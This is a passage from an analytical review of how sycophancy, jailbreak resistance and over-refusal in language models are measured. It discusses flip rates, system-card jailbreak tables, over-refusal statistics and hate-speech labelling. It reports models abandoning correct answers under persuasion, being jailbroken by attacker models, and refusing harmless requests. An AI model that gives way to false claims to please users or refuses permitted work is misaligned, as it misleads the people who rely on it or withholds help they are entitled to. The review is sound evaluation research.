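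Accuracy after pressure also depends on what the model knew at the start. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 55.85% of their knowledge questions correctly, had a flip rate of 51.08% and ended with an accuracy of 27.32%. These figures fit together:

0.5585 × (1 − 0.5108) = 0.2732

GPT-4o at first answered 363 of Tan and colleagues' 650 test questions correctly. Averaged over seven kinds of appeal, it kept about 178 of those right answers, or about 49%. Tan and colleagues write that the model retained its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases, but their formula divides by all 650 questions, including those it got wrong at the start.

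The follow rate can include answers that pressure did not change. Celebi and colleagues report an 18.4% follow rate for GPT-4o-mini, which is 240 of 1,302 questions. On 135 of these, the model had already given the same wrong answer before the user asserted it. On 57, it switched from the right answer to the asserted error, and on 48 it switched to that error from a different one. The model also changed 30 right answers to errors the user had not suggested, and kept 756 right answers. Its flip rate was therefore 87 of 843 initially right answers, or about 10%, and its misinformed rate was about 7%.

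A low flip rate is desirable only if the model can still accept corrections. In one of Shapira and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's resistance also made it reject good corrections.

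Even comparing receptiveness with the flip rate may not show whether a model recognises good arguments. In Tan and colleagues' knowledge test, GPT-4o corrected 85% of its wrong answers and abandoned 51% of its right ones. A model that yields whenever it is unsure could produce the same gap, because corrective messages reach it only on questions that it got wrong, where it is probably less certain.

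*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparing attack success rates often doesn't justify calling one model safer or one attack stronger. It treats each rate as an estimate of a precisely defined quantity. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measure of its own. For example, a rate based on the best of eight attempts should not be compared with one based on a single attempt.

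The judge's errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose a model grants 2% of harmful requests, and the judge correctly labels 90% of those replies but mislabels 5% of refusals as grants. The measured rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The standard formula also includes requests that the model would have granted without an attack, so the closest equivalent to a flip rate would use only the requests that the model refuses when asked plainly.

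### Checks outside the dialogue history

To track a model's answer over a conversation of several turns without influencing later turns, Tan et al. and Huang et al. ask the original question again after each persuasive message, record the answer, and leave this exchange out of the history for the next turn. If the exchange stayed in, the model might stick to its latest answer for the sake of consistency, and the repeated question might signal that this is a test.

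Huang and colleagues read the model's answer to a separate question from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. They use this check instead of the model's reply to the persuasive message because a model can reject the argument in its reply but still change its answer to the check. A model can also politely agree in its reply but still answer the check correctly. In ordinary use, people see only the reply, so the check can record an error that no user would see, or miss one that users would.

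The result also depends on which turns researchers score. A model that switches to a wrong answer after the second message and returns to the right one after the third has flipped if researchers count any wrong answer, but not if they count only the last answer. Cai counts a success in any of eight separate conversations, while Tan and colleagues report the answers after the third message of a single conversation.

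### Three results for GPT-4o-mini

Three tests of GPT-4o-mini suggest very different levels of robustness. Huang and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on general facts. Celebi and colleagues used exam-style questions from MMLU, and Tan and colleagues used its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

| | BoolQ | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 420 with two answers | 1,302 with four options | 650 multiple-choice |
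| Asserted error | The only other answer | An arbitrary wrong option | The most plausible wrong option |
| Pressure | Four messages after the first answer | One expert claim alongside the question | Three messages after the first answer |
| Measure | Misinformed rate | Follow rate | Flip rate |
| Result | 16% | 18% | 71% |

The different formulas do not explain the gap. On MMLU, the flip rate is about 10%, which is even further from 71% than the follow rate is. On BoolQ, the flip rate is the misinformed rate divided by initial accuracy, so GPT-4o-mini's flip rate would be 20% even if its initial accuracy were only 80%.

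The choice of questions is a more likely cause. Before persuasion, GPT-4o-mini answered only 43% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 65% on MMLU, and the BoolQ set contained only questions on which GPT-4o was confident. A model should give up weakly held answers more readily, as the Bayesian example showed. Huang and colleagues used the same procedure on different sets of questions, and GPT-4o-mini's misinformed rate was 16% on BoolQ but 57% on medical research.

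The studies also differ in how they chose the wrong answers to argue for. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the most plausible wrong option for each question and write most of the appeals. Their test of GPT-4o-mini therefore used the wrong answers it had judged most plausible, with arguments in its own style. Celebi and colleagues picked wrong options without regard to plausibility, and many of these would be easy to reject.

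The number of messages probably matters less. Tan and colleagues found that the first message had the largest effect, and the four messages in the BoolQ test produced few flips. Celebi and colleagues also asked the model to explain its answer, which may have led it to check the expert's claim. None of these studies varied the features one at a time on the same questions, so we don't know how much each contributed. For the same reason, a difference between a medical score from one test and a factual score from another may reflect the tests rather than the domains.

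## Harmful requests and judgements about social bias

Tests on harmful requests and hateful posts measure a model against a norm, whereas a factual question, such as the date of a battle, has the same answer under any company's rules. Whether a model should help a user find flaws in software depends on its developer's policy, and whether a post counts as hateful depends on the people who labelled it. In both domains, whether a changed response is a failure depends on the standard applied, which can vary with the user or the panel of labellers.

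### What a refusal test measures

A refusal test gives a model requests that the developer's policy forbids. A judge, often another language model, reads each reply and decides whether the model complied. Developers publish the results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The cards usually give the share of safe replies, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that share.

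For harmful requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly measures whether the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies, so a model can pass without refusing. For example, a model asked about a nerve agent could pass by explaining how doctors treat exposure and leaving out how to make the agent. For multi-turn jailbreaks, the judge considers whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm.

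Some scores are averages of grades. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI grades each attempt from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). An average of 0.97 could mean that three attempts in 100 were clearly disallowed, or that six in 100 were borderline and graded 0.5.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra for OpenAI, defines refusal differently. Its test, BioTIER, counts both full blocks and "soft" refusals, where a jury of models finds that the reply doesn't substantively answer the question. SecureBio has noted that the remaining replies can differ a good deal in risk, so two models with the same refusal rate may not be equally dangerous.

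A judge also has to see enough of the conversation. OpenAI uses some conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose, but the whole exchange can. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a similar problem with multi-turn jailbreaks, in which each step looks harmless. Labels that describe only the resulting harm don't help much in recognising the steps that led to it.

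### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Testers therefore also count how many harmless requests the model refuses when they resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how viruses enter cells. The biology results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show why testers need both measures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
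|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe replies to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe replies to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: over-refusal of harmless requests | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio: refusal of requests it marked for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: over-refusal of harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Dual-use requests could help with either legitimate research or building a weapon. OpenAI tested Astra without the product's other safeguards, while SecureBio tested it with them, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both found that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful biology requests but refused more of the harmless ones. Across a broader range of topics, OpenAI reports that Astra was safer and also refused fewer harmless requests, so an overall score can hide a worse trade-off in one subject.

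Over-refusals also outnumber unsafe replies, because harmless questions are far more common. Suppose a service receives a million harmless biology questions and 100 severe ones, and OpenAI's test rates apply. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would reduce unsafe replies from about six to almost none, but raise over-refusals from 11,000 to 22,000. The change could still be worthwhile if one of those six replies might help start an epidemic. The test prompts are harder than ordinary questions, so the real number of over-refusals would probably be lower.

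Over-refusal can also make a model look more robust than it is. OpenAI warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

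### How often current models give way

Models from the leading developers rarely comply with plainly stated harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless response rates of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1 on single requests that break its usage policy. The rate reached 99.78% for Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, an outside commentary that calls the test saturated and focuses more on over-refusal. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These refusals mainly involved prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

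Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, achieved results comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Jailbreaks are a harder test. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, including its own GPT-Red, which had instructions to get past GPT models. The table shows the share of these attacks that each model refused.

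| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The attacker models designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% therefore does not mean that an ordinary attacker would have beaten it 94% of the time. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, objects that Astra has an advantage because OpenAI could train it after seeing which attacks worked, while nobody had yet designed attacks against Astra itself.

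OpenAI partly addresses this objection by taking half the prompts from an attacker that produced none of the training data. Astra could not have scored above 90% in every category just by learning to recognise the attacker it trained against. But the table combines the two halves, so it does not show how much worse Astra did, if at all, on the unfamiliar attacker.

The models' ranking also changes with the type of request. GPT-6 Sol refused more of the biology and violence attacks than Luna, but fewer of the cybersecurity attacks. Even a single score for harmful requests alone would not show this difference.

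In a second test, attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. Repetition favours the attacker, as it did in Cai's test. If a model had a 1% chance of giving unsafe help in each independent attempt, it would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI considers the result promising evidence of generalisation, because the attackers were quite different from those used in training. The commentary points out that the worst-case rate is still far from 100% and concludes that a determined attacker will get past the model, so monitoring outside the model has to catch them. The two readings are compatible, since training can carry over to new attackers without stopping a persistent one.

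Results were better when attacks targeted the whole product, including its monitoring and filters. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, under which an attack must unlock forbidden content and is then assessed on how much of the model's ability remains. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. These searches had access to the model's private reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

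OpenAI's table groups attacks by intended harm rather than method, so it does not show how many relied on persuasion. A high score also does not establish that Astra would resist a false medical claim, because Astra could have learned to recognise dangerous subjects without getting better at judging arguments.

### Sycophancy in the same system cards

Some developers report sycophancy alongside resistance to misuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers safeguards and honesty, and its alignment assessment includes sycophancy. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in robustness to misuse, hallucination and sycophancy, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

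The improvements in sycophancy and misuse could have a common cause, or Anthropic could have trained for each separately. Comparing two versions of a model does little to distinguish these explanations, because it gives only one change in each measure and developers generally try to improve all of them at once. The increased susceptibility to harmful system prompts is more informative, because it shows that two measures of resistance to misuse can move in opposite directions within one model.

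OpenAI reports factual accuracy and jailbreak results in the same card, but its accuracy test uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error. The test measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. A model that is accurate in these conversations might still abandon a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one.

### When the right response depends on the user

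Developers can train a model to answer a request from one person and refuse the same request from another. OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable boundary. For accounts OpenAI considers high risk, the model refuses many dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would otherwise answer. OpenAI also runs a programme, Daybreak Blue, that gives approved security workers more access. On tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completes 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

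Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, the general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal that is correct for Fable 5.1 may be a mistake for Mythos 5.1.

The requests that count as forbidden also change as policies change. Claude Opus 5 lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers useful for defence, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. A test written under an older policy could count help with source code as a successful jailbreak. Researchers would have to check that the same requests were forbidden for each model before comparing attack success rates.

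Access programmes can also help deal with claimed authority. A company can check a security researcher's identity or employer before the conversation and set the model's boundary accordingly. The model can then refuse to relax that boundary for someone who merely claims to be a researcher, while real researchers still get help. Checking credentials wouldn't settle a disagreement over a historical date, because a verified historian can still be wrong.

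### Latent Hatred and its labels

No single company sets the norm for judging whether speech is hateful. Huang and colleagues took their social-bias questions from Latent Hatred, a dataset on implicit hate speech that ElSherief and colleagues published in 2021. Implicit hate speech expresses contempt for a group without slurs or open threats, for instance through stereotypes, irony or insinuation. Human annotators labelled the dataset.

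The invented remark "Funny how the shops started closing as soon as they moved in" contains no offensive words. A reader has to work out who "they" are and decide whether the writer is blaming them. Careful readers may disagree because they know different things about the place or have different views of what makes a remark hateful.

The label can then depend on who happened to be asked. Suppose 60% of possible annotators would call a post hateful, and a dataset uses the majority vote of three people chosen at random. The chance that at least two of them call it hateful is

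3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

A different panel would therefore reach the opposite label about 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% if 95% of annotators agreed. A model that changes its label for the first post may have moved from the majority view to a common minority one. A change is much harder to defend when 95% of annotators agree.

To limit ambiguity, Huang and colleagues used only the 448 of 795 posts that passed their filter for GPT-4o's confidence. But GPT-4o may be confident about posts that divide human readers, and the filter may remove posts that readers agree on but GPT-4o cannot interpret.

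New context can justify changing a judgement. Suppose a model judges the post "They have taken over the park again, and the council does nothing" to be hateful, and the user then explains that it is about geese. The model should reverse its judgement if it has no reason to doubt the explanation. But an attacker could give an equally plausible explanation for a post that was really about immigrants. A fair test would have to fix the context in advance, so that the persuasive message adds pressure but no new information about the post.

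### Excusing hateful posts and condemning harmless ones

A model can excuse a hateful post or condemn a harmless one. In a moderation system, the first mistake would leave abuse online, and the second would remove legitimate speech, perhaps including complaints in which people quote abuse they have received.

The misinformed rate that Huang and colleagues use combines two errors, excusing hateful posts and condemning harmless ones. Suppose half of the 448 posts were hateful and half harmless, and a model judged them all correctly at first. Its misinformed rate would be 25% whether persuasion made it excuse 112 hateful posts or condemn 112 harmless ones, although the consequences would be very different.

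Separate rates for the two directions would correspond roughly to attack success and over-refusal. A model that called every post hateful would never label a hateful post harmless, and a model that refused every request would never grant a harmful one, but the second rate would reveal the problem in both cases.

### Drawing out biased text

Recognising hateful text is a different skill from avoiding bias in one's own writing. A model might correctly label a hostile joke about a minority, then write a similar one when a user asks for a comic scene. It might also pass both tests but rely on a stereotype when a question leaves the answer open. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests for this last error. Anthropic ran it for a system card in May 2026. The card covers it in a section on bias and integrity, along with political even-handedness, and covers tests of harmful requests in another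 section.

People can also try to draw out bias, as some students did in the exercise Giarrusso and colleagues ran. All the attacks targeted one small model, Minerva-7B, so the exercise cannot show whether models that resist one kind of attack also resist the others.

The researchers classed gender and ethnic bias, along with privacy violations, as attacks on data, and harmful information and hallucinations as attacks on the model. This treats bias as something the model absorbed from its training text. By contrast, OpenAI's tests of requests that combine text and images include hate as a category of disallowed content. Attempts to produce hateful material are then treated like other jailbreaks, which succeed if they get past a refusal.

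### Does a bias judgement behave like a refusal or a fact?

When a user asks whether a post is hateful, the model has nothing to refuse, so it answers as it would a factual question. But safety training may have made the model less likely to excuse hateful language, so that it keeps to a verdict of "hateful" as it would keep to a refusal. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety alignment is the likely reason GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B resisted persuasion well on these posts, though the much larger Llama 3.3-70B changed its verdict on most of them.

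If that explanation is right, the model should be harder to talk into excusing a hateful post than into condemning a harmless one, since condemning a post carries little risk of appearing to endorse hate. If the model instead treats the judgement like a factual question, its resistance should depend mainly on its initial confidence and the quality of the argument. Two judgements made with equal confidence should then be about equally easy to reverse, whether the model first labelled the post hateful or harmless.

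An experiment could match hateful and harmless posts by the probability the model assigns to its first verdict, then argue for the opposite verdict with messages of similar strength. If 10% of the "hateful" verdicts and 45% of the "harmless" verdicts changed, that would suggest that judgements about social bias behave more like refusals, while rates of 25% and 28% would suggest that they behave more like factual answers. A lopsided result could also come from a tendency to answer "yes" when unsure, so researchers would need to repeat the test asking whether each post is acceptable.

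Testing a helpful-only version of the same model would be a stronger check. If safety training makes verdicts on hateful posts harder to change, the helpful-only version should excuse more of these posts under pressure but resist about as well on plain facts. If both versions resisted equally well on hateful posts, that resistance would have to come from something they share, such as pretraining.

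The available results do not settle whether models' judgements about social bias are less stable than their answers to factual questions. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence along with each answer could greatly change their robustness on the hate-speech questions. The effects ranged from a fall of 67 points for Qwen 2.5-7B to a rise of 38 for Llama 3.2-3B. The same request also caused large changes on general facts, lowering GPT-4o-mini's robustness by as much as 49 points and raising Mistral 7B's by 36.

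## Factual questions under persuasion

In 2023, chat models abandoned correct answers to many simple factual questions within a few persuasive messages. By 2025, the best models almost never abandoned a correct answer because one user claimed expertise. There is much less evidence about how well the newest models keep their correct answers under continued pressure.

### Four appeals and four messages

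Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, tested whether a conversation could make models change correct answers to simple factual questions. They took 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer and had GPT-4 write a false claim for each and messages supporting it. The questions were multiple-choice, with "don't know" as an extra option. They tried to persuade each model only on questions it had answered correctly.

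Every conversation opened with the bare false claim. Up to three more messages followed, all using the same one of four appeals:

- repetition, which only restates the claim
- logic, which adds invented facts and reasoning
- credibility, which cites the credentials of the speaker or a source
- emotion, which tries to arouse feelings such as sympathy or fear

After each message, the researchers asked the question again outside the dialogue history and continued only if the model still answered correctly. Huang and colleagues later used the same four appeals and the same kind of check.

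| Model | Right before persuasion | Flip rate after up to four messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72.2% | 50.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 50.9% | 63.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% | 78.2% |

Xu and colleagues call the last column a misinformed rate, but they divide by the answers that were right at first, so it is a flip rate as the term is used here. Models that answered more questions correctly at first were usually harder to mislead. The two smallest models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, are an exception. Vicuna-7B, a further fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answered fewer questions correctly at first but kept a larger share of its correct answers, so training can affect resistance separately from knowledge.

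GPT-4 leads partly because Xu and colleagues chose only questions it had already answered correctly. Even so, it missed 4.6% of them when the researchers asked again with slightly more randomness, before any persuasion. The lowest flip rate they report after the opening claim is 4.1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Logic was the most effective appeal in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and credibility in the other five. Repetition was never the most effective, but for ChatGPT and GPT-4, the flip rate after four bare assertions was between 1.4 and 2 times the rate after one.

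In roughly a quarter to a half of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the question set, the model agreed with the false claim in a reply but still answered the question correctly when asked separately. Counting from the replies alone would have given many more changed answers.

### One false claim from an expert

In November 2025, Celebi and colleagues published PARROT, which tests many more models with much briefer pressure. They asked 22 models 1,302 exam-style questions in 13 subjects, once plainly and once with an added sentence in which a self-described expert endorses a wrong option. The model sees this claim together with the question, before it has given an answer.

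Their main measure, the follow rate, ranged from 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B to 4% for GPT-5. The table also shows the flip rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right before the claim | Of these, lost | Flip rate | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 573 | 534 | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 939 | 701 | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1,048 | 405 | 39% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,109 | 151 | 14% | 17% |
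| GPT-4o | 974 | 76 | 8% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,156 | 84 | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,011 | 42 | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1,201 | 10 | 0.8% | 4% |

GPT-5 was persuaded less often than its follow rate implies. It gave the asserted wrong answer 47 times, but on 35 of those questions it had already chosen that answer without persuasion. Only seven of its 1,201 right answers changed to the asserted error, and three changed to some other error. Its accuracy rose under persuasion by four questions out of 1,302. Celebi and colleagues consider this consistent with training that makes answers more resistant to challenge, but the rise is too small to support that reading.

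The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same follow rate, but Gemini lost right answers nearly twice as often. GPT-4o made more mistakes to begin with, and some of them happened to match the claim.

In PARROT, GPT-4 lost 75% of its right answers to a single sentence, compared with 21% over up to four messages in the 2023 experiment, so more messages do not always make a test harder. The 2023 experiment used questions GPT-4 was known to answer correctly and began the persuasion after the model had answered. PARROT used harder questions, offered no "don't know" option and put the claim beside the question.

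One of Celebi and colleagues' examples shows that it can be difficult to judge whether deference is an error. GPT-4 was asked whether every ring, a type of structure in algebra, has a multiplicative identity. It first said no, but switched when a supposed mathematics professor said yes, citing the definitions in advanced texts as its reason. Celebi and colleagues call this justification fabricated, but many textbooks do require a ring to have an identity, and a professor's word is reasonable evidence about which convention applies.

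### Confidence in the asserted error

The expert's claim also changed the models' probabilities. On average, GPT-4's probability for the right option fell by 0.51 and its probability for the asserted wrong option rose by 0.69. For Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the first fell by 0.33 and the second rose by 0.65. The rise can exceed the fall because the other wrong options also lose probability. GPT-4 was more confident in the errors it adopted (94.8%) than it had been in its correct answers (86.9%). GPT-4.1's probabilities moved by only 0.01 and 0.02.

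Comparing these changes between models is less reliable because Celebi and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to reduce overconfidence. They divided the logarithm of each probability by a number that ranged from 1 for Qwen 2.5-1.5B to 5 for GPT-5. If one of two options leads by 6 on the logarithmic scale, its probability is 99.8% with a divisor of 1 and 88% with a divisor of 3. A model with a large divisor can therefore seem to change less than it did.

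The models also had to explain their answers. If they wrote the explanation first, their high confidence in the expert's wrong answer may come from that explanation as much as from the expert's authority, which is the problem Ma and colleagues describe.

### Differences between subjects

Celebi and colleagues report very large differences in follow rate between subjects and describe the figures as averages over all the models. Their 98% follow rate on global facts cannot be such an average, because it is inconsistent with their own table of results for five models.

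| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 9% | 15% | 22% | 98% | 100% |
| International law | 5% | 12% | 18% | 94% | 98% |
| Professional medicine | 4% | 9% | 14% | 76% | 84% |
| Elementary mathematics | 0% | 6% | 9% | 43% | 97% |

The 98% follow rate for global facts is GPT-4's own result and can't be the average over all 22 models. The five follow rates for global facts add up to 244%, so even if the other 17 models had followed every claim, the average would be (244 + 1,700) / 22, or about 88%. The figures quoted for international law (94%) and elementary mathematics (43%) also match GPT-4 alone, so they describe one old model.

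All five models had their highest follow rate on global facts. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were most resistant on elementary mathematics, where a model can recalculate the answer. For GPT-5, though, the differences between subjects may have little to do with persuasion. Its answers matched the asserted error 47 times across 13 subjects. Pressure produced at most 12 of those matches, and the rest were errors it made anyway. GPT-5 will therefore have a higher follow rate in subjects where it makes more errors of its own, even if pressure never changes its answers.

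### Margin and push

Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform most where they are least certain. The international law results fit this explanation poorly if certainty is measured by accuracy, because GPT-4 answered 85% of those questions correctly and still followed 94% of the claims. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of certainty because it does not show whether a model chose the right option by a wide or a narrow margin.

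De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, turn this idea into a formula. Their margin for the truth is the same kind of log ratio that Yao and colleagues call firmness, here between the probabilities of the right answer and the wrong one. Write S₀ for the margin before a persuasive message and ΔS for the change that the message causes. The model flips when

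S₀ > 0 and S₀ + ΔS < 0

so the push towards the wrong answer has to be larger than the original margin.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.60 on another, with the rest going to the wrong answer. The margins, in log-odds, are about 2.9 and 0.4. A message that lowers both margins by 1.5 flips only the second answer. The first margin falls to 1.4, a probability of 0.81, and the second falls to −1.1, a probability of 0.25.

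The condition is true by definition, so it is not evidence that confidence protects a model. It is an open question whether robust models have larger margins, are pushed less by persuasion, or both.

### Size and instruction tuning

To separate the two effects, De Marez and colleagues tested 56 versions of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the answers. They kept only questions on which the model already favoured the right answer and produced it unaided in at least one of 20 attempts.

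They then asked each question with 13 different additions to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer, and five were controls that supplied a social setting without endorsing any answer, such as a user who mentions being a professor. Averaged over the models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of the right answers and a random person's testimonial flipped 46%. A user's own opinion flipped 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. A bribe flipped 33%, and the opinion of a majority flipped 21%. Each of the five controls flipped less than 1%.

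The controls separate the expert's status from the endorsed answer, which no condition in PARROT does. Status alone had almost no effect, and an expert's endorsement was only slightly more damaging than an ordinary person's.

Larger models were generally more robust, and the effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. Instruction tuning lowered the worst-case flip rate, meaning the rate under whichever message caused the most flips, in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Where instruction tuning raised the rate in models below 7 billion parameters, the median increase was 42 percentage points. Developers therefore cannot assume that a small instruction-tuned model resists persuasion better than its base version.

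On questions that both versions of a model initially got right, instruction tuning reduced the average flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Nearly all of this reduction came from a larger margin. The median margin grew by 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by more than 40,000. The push also grew, by a median of 2.67, but instruction-tuned models produce more extreme probabilities in general. After adjusting for that, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how strongly the two versions responded to pressure.

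With bribery, instruction tuning greatly increased the median answer's margin but lowered the flip rate by only 0.7 points. Flips depend on the answers with small margins, and the median is a poor measure of those. Tuning prevented 327 flips that occurred in the base models but introduced 301 new ones.

De Marez and colleagues point out that calibrating overconfident models by making them less sure of themselves could remove some of the margin that protects correct answers, but they have not tested this. The matched comparison covers only 87 distinct questions, and the average benefit of instruction tuning is not reliable across model pairs because tuning helps at some model sizes and hurts at others. All the tests used two-option questions and a single message, and none included a frontier model.

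### Confident answers that still flip

A small margin cannot explain every flip. De Marez and colleagues cite a case from Sharma and colleagues in which GPT-4 switched answers despite stating 98.9% confidence. More recently, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines eleven frontier models by replaying the same answer with and without one line of pushback and measuring the difference.

Pushback had several times more effect on questions where a model was close to undecided. But questions answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected models, possibly because confident answers are much more common. For example, if pushback flips 5% of 800 confident answers and 20% of 200 nearly undecided ones, each group contributes 40 flips. Restricting a test to confident answers would lower the flip rate in this example, but would leave half the failures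 in place.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the models' ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion was also almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely challenged the answer. GPT-5's strong result against an expert's claim may therefore be a poor predictor of how it responds to plain doubt. Adding a written rationale to the model's earlier answer made the answer more stable when nobody challenged it, but helped less under pressure. The experiments cover moral judgements and arithmetic with one-sentence pushback, so the proportions could differ for general facts.

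### What longer pressure adds

Single-claim tests are becoming too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5 loses only ten answers out of 1,201, so a better model could beat it by at most ten. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose testing each model mainly on items it passes about half the time. They place models and items on a common scale, where a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty β with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)).

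One of their four scales measures resistance to sycophancy over several turns. Nine reference models scored from −2.44 to 2.18. At difficulty 0, the lowest-scoring model would pass an item about 8% of the time and the highest-scoring about 90%. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 3.13, above this range, so the researchers generated harder items to place it more accurately. The reference models are open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, so the position of frontier models on this scale is unknown.

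*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* tested frontier models under sustained pressure, comparing eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations of up to 20 turns, a user tried to talk each model out of five basic facts, such as that the Earth is round and that two plus two is four. The user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model trained on text can know anything, exploited earlier concessions and criticised how the model argued. None of the messages offered specific evidence against the facts.

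The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. Some of the newer ones resisted those appeals, spotted the contradictions the user was trying to create and rejected the user's premises. All of them eventually gave way in at least one conversation, usually after they conceded that their knowledge was limited in general and then applied that point to the fact in question.

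This shows that such failures occur in recent models, but not how often. The paper counted a model as having given way if, in any of five runs, it either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement. Xu and colleagues would have recorded suspended judgement as "don't know", separately from a flip. The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that the conversation stops when the model gives way and in another that it always runs for 20 turns. Its results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's flip rate of 0.8%, because the two measure different things.

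*FIGS* (2026) describes another multi-turn test, SYCON Bench, which applies five rounds of pushback and records when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. In the debate part, the test assigns the model its position, so a model that gives it up may not be giving up a fact. *FIGS* also objects that the user never supplies a good reason to change, so a stubborn model scores as well as one with sound judgement. *SPINE* (2026) is a newer test of sycophancy under sustained pressure. No one seems to have published a flip rate yet for the newest flagship models on plain facts over several turns.

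Developers' general sycophancy scores are no substitute for testing whether a model keeps a correct answer under persuasion. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit measures excessive praise, agreement and apology that nobody asked for. A model could improve on all of these and still abandon a correct date when a user keeps insisting it is wrong.

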